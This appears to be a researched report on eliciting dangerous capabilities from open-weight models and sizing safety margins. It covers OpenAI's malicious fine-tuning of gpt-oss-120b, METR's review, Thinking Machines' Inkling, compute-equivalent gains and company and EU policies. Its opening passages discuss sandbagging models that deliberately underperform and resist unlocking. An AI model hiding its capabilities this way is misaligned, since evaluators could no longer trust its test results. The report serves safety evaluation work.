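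To see how much this mattered, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that had the lock from the beginning, instead of adding it to a finished model. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock. The difference is modest, but the models had only 18 million parameters and performed a toy task. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that their own sandbaggers might be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning.

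Some evidence comes from skills that nobody hid. The 29 worked solutions improved the mathematics of an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, and the random weight changes also worked on an ordinary model, OLMo 3. But researchers know about these cases because the elicitation succeeded. A natural skill that no method has yet elicited looks the same as a missing one, so nobody can calculate how often fine-tuning fails to find such skills.

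### When "upper bound" is a fair description

A developer can fairly call a test result an upper bound if the developer specifies who the bound applies to, what resources and methods they use, and how long the bound is meant to hold. For example, a developer might write that until the end of June, five professional programmers with $50,000, ordinary customer access and methods public on January 1 could not get the model to solve more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. Evidence can support or undermine this claim, but failed tests can do neither for the general claim that the model can't carry out cyberattacks.

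To support the claim, the developer has to show that its testers were at least as good as the five programmers. Listing methods isn't enough. The company that received half marks for elicitation in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had listed prompting, fine-tuning and tool use.

The testers need at least as many resources as the attackers, or the developer has to adjust for the difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 200 attempts on average. Testers who try 100 times have about a 61% chance of seeing only failures (0.995^100). Attackers who try 1,000 times have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The comparison should also cover training data and expert time, since an attacker with a good set of worked examples may not need much computing power.

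The methods should include whatever the attackers could use. For customers with text access only, that means prompts, tools and scaffolding, and fine-tuning is a sensible way to allow for prompts that the testers didn't think of. For people with the weights, it means supervised fine-tuning on good examples of the dangerous task, and RL wherever the results can be scored. The developer should publish these details with the score. *Frontier Lag* argues that without them, a claim about what a model can do only describes how someone tested it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* would also have developers publish the conditions, but label the score a lower bound. The same score can be a lower bound on what the model can do and an upper bound on what, say, five programmers will get from it by June.

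The period should be short enough that new methods are unlikely to overturn the result before the next test. If the developer wants the bound to hold for longer, it has to add an allowance for methods that don't exist yet, and the bound becomes partly a forecast. The developer of an open-weight model could still make an honest claim about what a small group will be able to do in the first six months after release, but the group will still have the weights after that, whatever a new test shows.

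## What happened when developers tried to find the worst case themselves?

OpenAI tried to find the worst case for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, an approach called malicious fine-tuning (MFT). Biology scores rose substantially, mainly because the model stopped refusing and learned to use a web browser better. Cybersecurity scores hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that even a well-equipped attacker could not get the model to the company's "High" threshold in either field.

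Developers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that attackers don't have to use a model as released.

### The assumed attacker

The study assumes an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for RL, the ability to collect training data on the harmful subject, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it. OpenAI's researchers acted as this attacker, using the company's best internal RL methods. This is what Clymer calls human-bounding elicitation, in which the testers are probably more skilled than the people they stand in for.

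Wallace and colleagues describe the budget only as seven figures, which is large compared with the $20 experiments on mathematics. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. That would cost $5.3 million to $6.3 million at the rental prices that Rank and colleagues give, so $1 million would buy 16% to 19% of the computing used in the original run. Someone with a budget near $10 million could pay for the whole run, so it would have to be a lack of expertise and data that stops them from building their own model.

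OpenAI tested two of the three kinds of risk that its *Preparedness Framework* tracks. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because the model was far below the threshold for that risk and seemed unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

The researchers first made a helpful-only version by using RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This version refused almost none of them and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They also trained one version to do as well as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

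### Biology: large gains, mostly from ending refusals

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned and to answer biology questions from public and private datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the researchers made extra training data for that skill. They then gave the model four tests.

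| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions about things people usually learn through practice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
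| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures that specialists have used themselves | 36.4% | Below |

The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version beat the expert score. Testing only the released version would have missed that the model could outdo specialists, at least in writing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and the model no longer refusing, and a smaller part to better biological skills.

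The researchers mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below High. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Having the fine-tuned model answer each question several times and taking the most common answer did not raise its scores.

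### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

The cybersecurity training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed program or network to obtain a hidden piece of text. Obtaining the text proves that the attack worked, so software can grade each attempt. OpenAI trained the model with RL on 264 of these challenges, giving it a terminal, standard security tools and a browser, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

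On the professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three points below o3 in the OpenAI model card's version of the results.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. The hardest one requires moving between several machines and combining several weaknesses in an online shop. Every model scored 0% without help. With hints, some models scored above zero in the paper, which tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, but none did in the model card, which covers the release version.

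Wallace and colleagues consider poor performance on the ranges a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for autonomous cyberattacks. This is reasonable, since four of the five ranges were easy and the researchers expect a security professional to solve all five. Zero successes still leave some doubt. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and a model with a 5% chance of success per trial would fail all 30 about 21% of the time (0.95^30).

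The researchers tried other methods in case RL was the wrong one. They fine-tuned the model on successful solutions by a precursor to o3. They also had it propose several next commands at each step and choose the best. None of the extra methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Finally, they estimated what persistence alone could achieve. Repeated attempts by the same model are not fully independent, because a model that misunderstands a challenge tends to misunderstand it again. They therefore adjusted the usual formula for pass@k to

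pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and α describes how much each new attempt adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. After fitting this curve to their results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. In their view, a well-funded group could make that many attempts while searching open-source code for flaws on its own computers, but would probably be put off from doing so on a live system where it wanted to avoid notice.

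### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and browsing the web, which helped most in biology, could do little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases, and it found something that helped in only 4%.

Most of the failures came from weak general agentic skill, the ability to work through a long task with tools, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored useful hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss extensively in agentic skill before the study, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that 264 more challenges made little difference.

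If they are right, cheap further training may add little once a developer has brought out most of a model's latent ability itself. In the experiments where training on a few dozen examples, or training only a handful of parameters, greatly improved a model's mathematics, the models had much more room to improve. Qwen2.5-32B solved 8 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME before its $20 of training, whereas gpt-oss-120b gets 95.8% on the same competition as released, without tools. OpenAI has already brought out most of that model's mathematical ability, which leaves little for an outsider to add, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the result.

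The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* provides a rough comparison with a much weaker model, which started at 33.1% on a mathematics test called MATH. RL raised its scores by 10.2 points on MATH and by 9.7 points on a test of threat analysis. The model's general reasoning still had room to improve, and its performance in security improved along with it.

The explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI study doesn't establish it. Giving up too soon and mismanaging time could be signs of underperformance. The model might have had the skill to finish an attack but not the habit of persisting, and 264 challenges may have been too few to teach that habit. A direct test would give the same security training to a version of gpt-oss from before its main RL run. If that version improved a great deal and the finished one didn't, the main RL run would be the likely reason.

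### What the study may have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their datasets were fairly small and covered the relevant skills unevenly. The security challenges included plenty of cryptography but no unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolding was basic, although other researchers had improved results by dividing work among several agents and helping them keep track of what they had done. They also did no further pretraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, so an attacker who trained the model on the missing documents might give it knowledge that RL couldn't provide.

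The comparison with other open-weight models has a different problem, which is that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be dangerous but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 without doing the same. This understates what attackers could do with those models, and so probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds beyond models already available. It doesn't affect the comparison with the High threshold.

The company's descriptions of the result differ. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Wallace as saying that the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. The model card notes that the cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. Both descriptions can be fair, because the upper bound applies only to an attacker with the skills, budget and methods the study specifies. The study does not specify how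 long the bound should hold.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method before release. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run of the method on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. It could recommend better elicitation or additional tests, as long as OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

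METR made 17 recommendations and labeled six urgent. In METR's view, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

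Some of these changes affected the results. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also added the extra training data on laboratory mistakes because METR had advised it to train on material closer to that test.

METR cared about ProtocolQA because it seemed likely to decide the rating. METR describes o3 as close to the High threshold, and at the time o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. A model that matched o3 on the other three tests and was much better at finding laboratory errors might therefore have counted as High. Another outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it is an imperfect measure of real laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it on the grounds that no other test gave the same information.

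OpenAI only partly carried out one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for a High rating. When METR raised this again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them, explain its reasoning or describe how it had registered them. The model card gives one indicative figure, the 36.4% expert score on TroubleshootingBench, but not how many such scores a model would have to beat. The fine-tuned model scored below the experts on some tests and above them on others, but readers can't tell how close it came to a different rating.

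METR also points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider organizations with more resources than the assumed attacker, even ones that meant no harm. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the retraining. This is a serious omission for an open-weight release, because one purpose of open weights is to let others publish improved versions.

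METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says it made one substantial edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft, and that its conclusions did not change. The wider review produced 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them.

### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026, along with a smaller version, Inkling-Small. It described its safety testing briefly in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and in more detail in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*.

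Thinking Machines tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to use it. It also gave four outside organizations early access. One, FAR.AI, tried to elicit dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects. The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them for hazardous skills. It found that these versions offered no new help with CBRN or cyber tasks and were comparable to existing open-weight models. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add materially to the risk such models already pose.

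The company describes the fine-tuning as an attempt to "elicit worst-case capabilities", but the work it reports is closer to the first half of OpenAI's study. Training a model to comply does not show what it could do after being trained on biology or security tasks, and in AISI's contest, compliance training did not remove the sandbagging.

| | OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Thinking Machines, Inkling |
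|---|---|---|
| Training to stop refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Training to raise skill in biology and cybersecurity | Yes | None described |
| Outside involvement | Three reviewers of the method, one of whom also tested the model | Four organizations that tested the model |
| Scores on dangerous-capability tests | Published | Not published |
| Basis for the conclusion | The High threshold, and comparison with other open models | Comparison with other open models |

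Inkling is also the stronger model. It scores 87.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b without tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Inkling scores 77.6% and gpt-oss-120b scores 62.4%. The two companies' test conditions may differ, but Inkling probably had more latent capabilities to find, and its developer described a less demanding search.

Thinking Machines published detailed scores for general ability and for refusals, including Inkling's 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to harmful requests. Refusal scores are the least informative for an open-weight model because, as the company acknowledges, refusals aren't a durable safeguard. Without the CBRN and cyber results, outsiders can't check how close the fine-tuned versions came to the comparison models, or whether the tests were hard enough to distinguish between them.

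None of this shows that Inkling is dangerous. Models with similar or better general scores, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, were already available to download, so the conclusion about added risk may well be right. But Thinking Machines also runs Tinker, which lets customers fine-tune Inkling on their own data, so it is unusually well placed to find out what a determined customer could train the model to do.

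Industry guidance is starting to include worst-case fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before an open-weight release and treat ordinary test scores as a lower bound. Outside researchers have also applied the idea to specialized biology models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that common techniques could recover harmful knowledge that developers had tried to filter out.

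### Later evidence

A later OpenAI product supports the idea that specialized training adds little to an already well-trained model. In August 2026 the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a closed model for people who defend computer systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), it responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, compared with 1.5% for the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differed much less in skill. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes OpenAI as rating both models High and neither Critical. The Next Web noted that the specialist did worse than Sol at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. However, OpenAI built this model as a product and wasn't looking for the worst case.

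Evidence from outsiders is more mixed. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes two projects that trained models for capture-the-flag challenges. CTF-Dojo provided a large collection of practice environments, and Cyber-Zero made training data from solutions that people had published online, without running any of the challenges. Both improved benchmark results. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, since a model with less agentic training has more to gain. It also shows that people outside the largest companies can get data for this kind of training.

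The clearest later gain on gpt-oss came from researchers at NVIDIA, who didn't change the weights. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b on the problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Contestants may submit at most 50 solutions per problem, so the researchers had to generate thousands of programs and pick the right ones to submit.

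Their method, GenCluster, has the model write up to 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The model also writes programs that produce test inputs, and others that check whether those inputs follow the rules. GenCluster runs every candidate on 100 of these inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. The model then compares representatives of different groups in pairs, and GenCluster submits candidates from the groups that win most often.

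With 50 programs for each part, the system scored 332 points out of 600. With 5,000, it scored 447, enough for a gold medal. The score also depended heavily on how the system chose among the programs.

| How the system chose among 5,000 programs | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300 |
| By agreement with the most common outputs | 314 |
| GenCluster | 447 |

Choosing among samples by agreement hardly beat choosing at random, much as OpenAI found when it took the model's most common answer in biology. A researcher who tried only voting would have concluded that extra samples barely helped on this task either. Samadi and colleagues published a better way of choosing in October 2025, two months after the release, and it works on every copy of gpt-oss people had already downloaded.

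The result doesn't overturn OpenAI's conclusion about cybersecurity. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and gpt-oss was already good at programming, while on the cyber ranges it failed at long tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, finding the hidden text shows that an attempt worked, so a better way of choosing among attempts would add little. It could matter more against a live system, where an attacker has few chances before someone notices and would want to pick the best plan beforehand.

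A bigger test of the forecast is whether outsiders can give gpt-oss the persistence and tool skills it lacked. OpenAI did this quickly with its closed models. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, the month gpt-oss came out, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. The company linked its models' growing abilities to how long they could work on their own. An outsider might not achieve similar gains, because gpt-oss is a different model and the assumed attacker lacks some of OpenAI's resources. But the study found that gpt-oss failed mostly because it lacked general agentic skill, which developers train hard for commercial reasons. As their methods become public, people with no interest in hacking can apply them to gpt-oss. Anyone with the weights could measure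 any improvement by repeating the professional capture-the-flag tests, which use public challenges.

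## How large should a safety margin be?

OpenAI's worst-case study did not give a date after which its estimate would no longer hold. A developer can allow for later gains by releasing a model only if it scores well below the capability threshold, and that distance is the safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 50 hacking tasks out of 100 and the model solves 20. The developer can't tell from the gap of 30 tasks how soon better methods will close it. To estimate that, the developer needs to measure both the gap and the effect of better methods in the same unit, usually training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model.

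### Converting an improvement into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is how many times more pretraining compute would give the same improvement as a given enhancement. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model that a developer trained as efficiently as possible with an amount of compute *F*.
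2. Measure the score of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate *F*′, the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide *F*′ by *F*.

If a web browser raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and the model would need five times the training compute to reach 55% without it, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5.

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers and ran no experiments of their own, so they could often calculate only a minimum for the size of a gain. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 20 times as much training compute. The tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training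 compute on those tests.

| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding that creates an agent | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
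| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were between 5 and 30. The one-time cost was never more than about 10% of the cost of pretraining and was often below 0.1%. The paper cites an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and 0.1% of that is $50,000.

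Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure, but think the figures together give a fair idea of what an enhancement is worth. The figures also tend to come from the tests where each method did best. Putting solved examples in the prompt was worth a factor of more than 26 on one set of language tests and less on others. OpenAI's InstructGPT training was worth a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions, and nothing on many other tests.

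These numbers are out of date. In 2023 a user could greatly improve a model's performance by asking it to reason step by step, but developers now train models to do this before release, so the request adds little. The method of measurement has lasted, and so has the proposal for a "safety buffer", under which developers would apply protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider hazardous.

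### How long a margin lasts

Let *M* be the compute a model would need to reach the threshold without any enhancement, divided by the compute-equivalent level of the model under test. If *M* is 4, the model is at a quarter of the threshold level. A single enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 would take it to 5/4 of the threshold level, which is 25% past it.

To find *M* from a test score, the developer has to know how scores rise with compute. If each doubling adds 15 tasks, a model that solves 20 tasks is two doublings short of 50, so *M* is 4. At that rate, a fivefold enhancement, which is equivalent to 2.3 doublings, adds about 35 tasks and brings the score to 55. If each doubling adds only 10 tasks, the same gap is three doublings and *M* is 8. If each doubling adds 30, *M* is 2. The developer usually has to extrapolate this curve, because it may not have a model above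 the threshold to measure.

New methods reduce the margin over time. If the best available enhancements improve by a factor *g* each year, a model that starts at 1/*M* of the threshold level will be at *g*^*t*/*M* after *t* years. It reaches the threshold when *g*^*t* equals *M*, so the margin lasts

*t* = ln *M* / ln *g* years.

With *M* = 4 and *g* = 2.5, that is 1.386/0.916, or about 1.5 years. The value of 2.5 for *g* is only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it.

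| Margin *M* | *g* = 2 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 5 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 months | 18 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 30 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 30 | 59 months | 45 months | 25 months | 18 months |

These figures assume that the testers used every method that existed on the day of the test. If they missed enhancements worth a factor *e*, the margin has to cover those as well. A margin that should last *L* years must then be at least

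*M* = *e* × *g*^*L*.

Suppose the testers missed one fivefold enhancement, and *g* is 2.5. A developer that retests its closed model every six months needs a margin of about 8. A developer that wants its result for an open-weight model to hold for three years needs a margin of about 78. If the testers had missed nothing, the margins would be 1.6 and 16. A fivefold enhancement is equivalent to about 21 months of progress at this rate, so thorough elicitation before release may be a better use of effort than lowering the threshold.

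### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that gains multiply, which is sometimes true. In the work that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, cleaned training data produced a gain of more than 67 times in mathematics, and adding a vote among many answers raised the total to more than 2,000 times. But when two methods fix the same weakness, the second adds little. Voting did not improve the biology scores of OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss. Davidson and colleagues did not determine how much enhancements could achieve in combination.

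Gains can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this for pretraining methods with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with one unit of compute and another in 2026 with three units and better methods. The 2025 methods would have needed ten units to match the second model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company uses the new methods with only one unit, they match what the old ones could do with 2.5 units. Part of the apparent gain came from using the new methods on a larger model. A released model stays the same size, so its margin should be based on the smaller gain, measured without scaling up. With *M* = 4, a yearly gain of 2.5 times gives 18 months, while 3.3 times gives 14.

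The second assumption is that benchmark scores track hazard. A CEG is specific to one benchmark, and the same intervention can have very different effects on two dangerous skills. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's biology scores substantially but barely changed its cybersecurity scores. A single margin for both would have been too narrow for one or needlessly wide for the other. A CEG also can't account for refusals, because extra pretraining compute doesn't make a model stop refusing. A developer should therefore measure the margin from the score of a helpful-only version of the model.

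The formula also assumes smooth progress, and the arrival of reasoning models is a good reason to doubt that. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, released less than a year later. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. But GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the increase came from reinforcement learning. A developer that had based its safety margin on the gains of the previous few years would probably have set it too small.

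### Estimates that include reasoning training

A more recent paper, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much open-weight models improve when the quality of their pretraining stays the same. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the pretraining loss of each base model and fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's capability from that loss and the release date. He measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

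For a given pretraining loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%, interval 35% to 75%) came from something other than better pretraining, mainly post-training. If Lorica's scores for GPT-4o and o3 are on the same index, as they appear to be, the 22-point gap between them equals more than three years of gains at the average rate of 6.9 points a year.

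Ivanov's result is in index points, but the margin formula needs a factor of compute. A rough conversion is possible if index points rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. If a year of total progress at the open-weight frontier were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, 52% of it would be equivalent to an increase of 10^0.52, or 3.3 times, and a margin of 4 would last 14 months. If total progress were equivalent to a thirtyfold increase, *g* would be 5.9 and the margin would last nine months. Nobody has established the right conversion, but in both cases the margin would last less than the 18 months in the first example.

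This may overstate the threat from small groups. The gains came from developers that could afford long RL runs, and each applied its newest methods to its own model. An outsider working on last year's weights would have to reproduce that training. The experiments in mathematics show that outsiders can sometimes do so very cheaply, but there is no comparable yearly estimate for hazardous skills. Ivanov is also unsure whether the trend applies to closed models.

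### What companies and the European Union require

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had some of the most concrete rules. It called for full testing when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for more efficient methods) reached four times that of the last fully tested model. It also called for retesting once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic then had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training methods.

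Just before a retest, a model could have nearly four times the effective compute of the last one tested and benefit from nearly six months of new methods. At *g* = 2.5, six months of new methods contributes a factor of 1.6, so the earlier test would have needed a margin of about 6.3 to cover both. At *g* = 10, it would have needed 12.6. The policy did not define "surprising", so a company that expects slow progress can call any faster progress a surprise, even if other people predicted it.

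The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protection in place before a model reached the next safety level. According to GovAI, the versions up to 2.2 kept the first version's main elements. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The main parts of the February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), are recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and Risk Reports with their own rules on timing, contents, redactions and external review. The safety levels that used to organize the policy are now covered by notes in an appendix.

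Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, keeps this structure. Regular assessment and publication therefore continue, but readers will probably have to look in the relevant model's Risk Report to find how much room Anthropic leaves below a threshold. Anthropic lists versions 3.0 to 3.3 as taking effect between February 24 and May 26, so version 3.4 was the fifth in 19 weeks. At that pace, Anthropic could revise the policy a dozen times during the life of a margin meant to last 18 months.

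Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind leaves a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level. Crossing the threshold signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of testing. The framework's first version, from May 2024, aimed to repeat the tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions dropped those numbers but still called for regular testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for reassessment as methods improve, but has no numerical margin.

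The European Union's code of practice, from July 2025, is more explicit about what a margin has to cover. Companies that sign it agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for gains in capability after the assessment (*g* in the notation above), tests that failed to bring out what the model could do (*e*), and safeguards that stop working. The code also requires elicitation with state-of-the-art methods, including fine-tuning, and asks companies to consider how accurate similar past assessments have been. It leaves the size of the margin to the company.

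*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment from the nonprofit SaferAI, holds that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Its scores for 12 companies' frameworks suggest that most don't give outsiders enough information to check a margin. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion in that part would still have scored only 39%.

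Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, it is unclear where a safety margin should start. The scores measure written commitments, so a company might do better or worse in practice, and Anthropic's result predates the rewrite of its framework. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay vague, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, and a violation is easier to prove when the framework contains a number.

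### The cost of a wide margin and the risk of a narrow one

A wide margin blocks models that would never have become dangerous. If the effective compute of leading developers' models grows tenfold each year, it takes about 23 months to grow 78-fold. A developer with a 78-fold margin would therefore have to stop publishing weights almost two years before the best models reached the threshold. OpenAI already rates some of its closed models High in cybersecurity, and open models trail closed ones by only a few months. A 78-fold margin below High would rule out nearly every competitive open-weight release, including many that add little to what people can already download.

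The gpt-oss case supports this objection in cybersecurity, where a margin of 5 or more would have guarded against a gain that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't produce. In biology, METR considered o3 close to the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on several tests, so any sizable margin would probably have prevented the release. OpenAI relied on thorough elicitation instead, which reduces *e* but doesn't cover later progress.

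Narrow margins depend on forecasts of that progress, and recent forecasts have tended to be too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) observes that in late 2026 AI was speeding up research several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumed very rapid progress.

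Forecasting which skills will appear is even harder. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would emerge at which level of pretraining loss. A developer could have forecast the loss perfectly and still not have known when a model would learn to find software flaws.

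A developer that sets too wide a margin for an open-weight model can still publish the weights later, once it has better evidence or similar models are available. If the margin is too narrow, the developer can't take back weights it has already published. This favors a wide margin for open weights, at least in areas where the developer hasn't tried hard to find the worst case. The case for a wide margin is weaker for a closed model, because a developer that sees its margin shrinking can add protection at the next retest.

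A developer should also allow for its own uncertainty about *g*. Suppose it thinks *g* is equally likely to be 2 or 10. A margin of 4 would last 24 months in the first case and about seven months in the second. If the developer waited for the average of the two, almost 16 months, before retesting, it would have an even chance of being more than eight months late.

### Whether a fixed margin can hold

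In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

If a company retests twice a year, the loss would fall by 0.078 between tests at the new rate, compared with 0.011 at the old one, so the next model may differ more from the last one tested. To keep the change between tests as small as before, the company would have to retest about every 26 days. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR puts the increase in the rate at four to ten times, depending on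 how it fits the trend. Across that range, the company would have to retest every 18 to 46 days.

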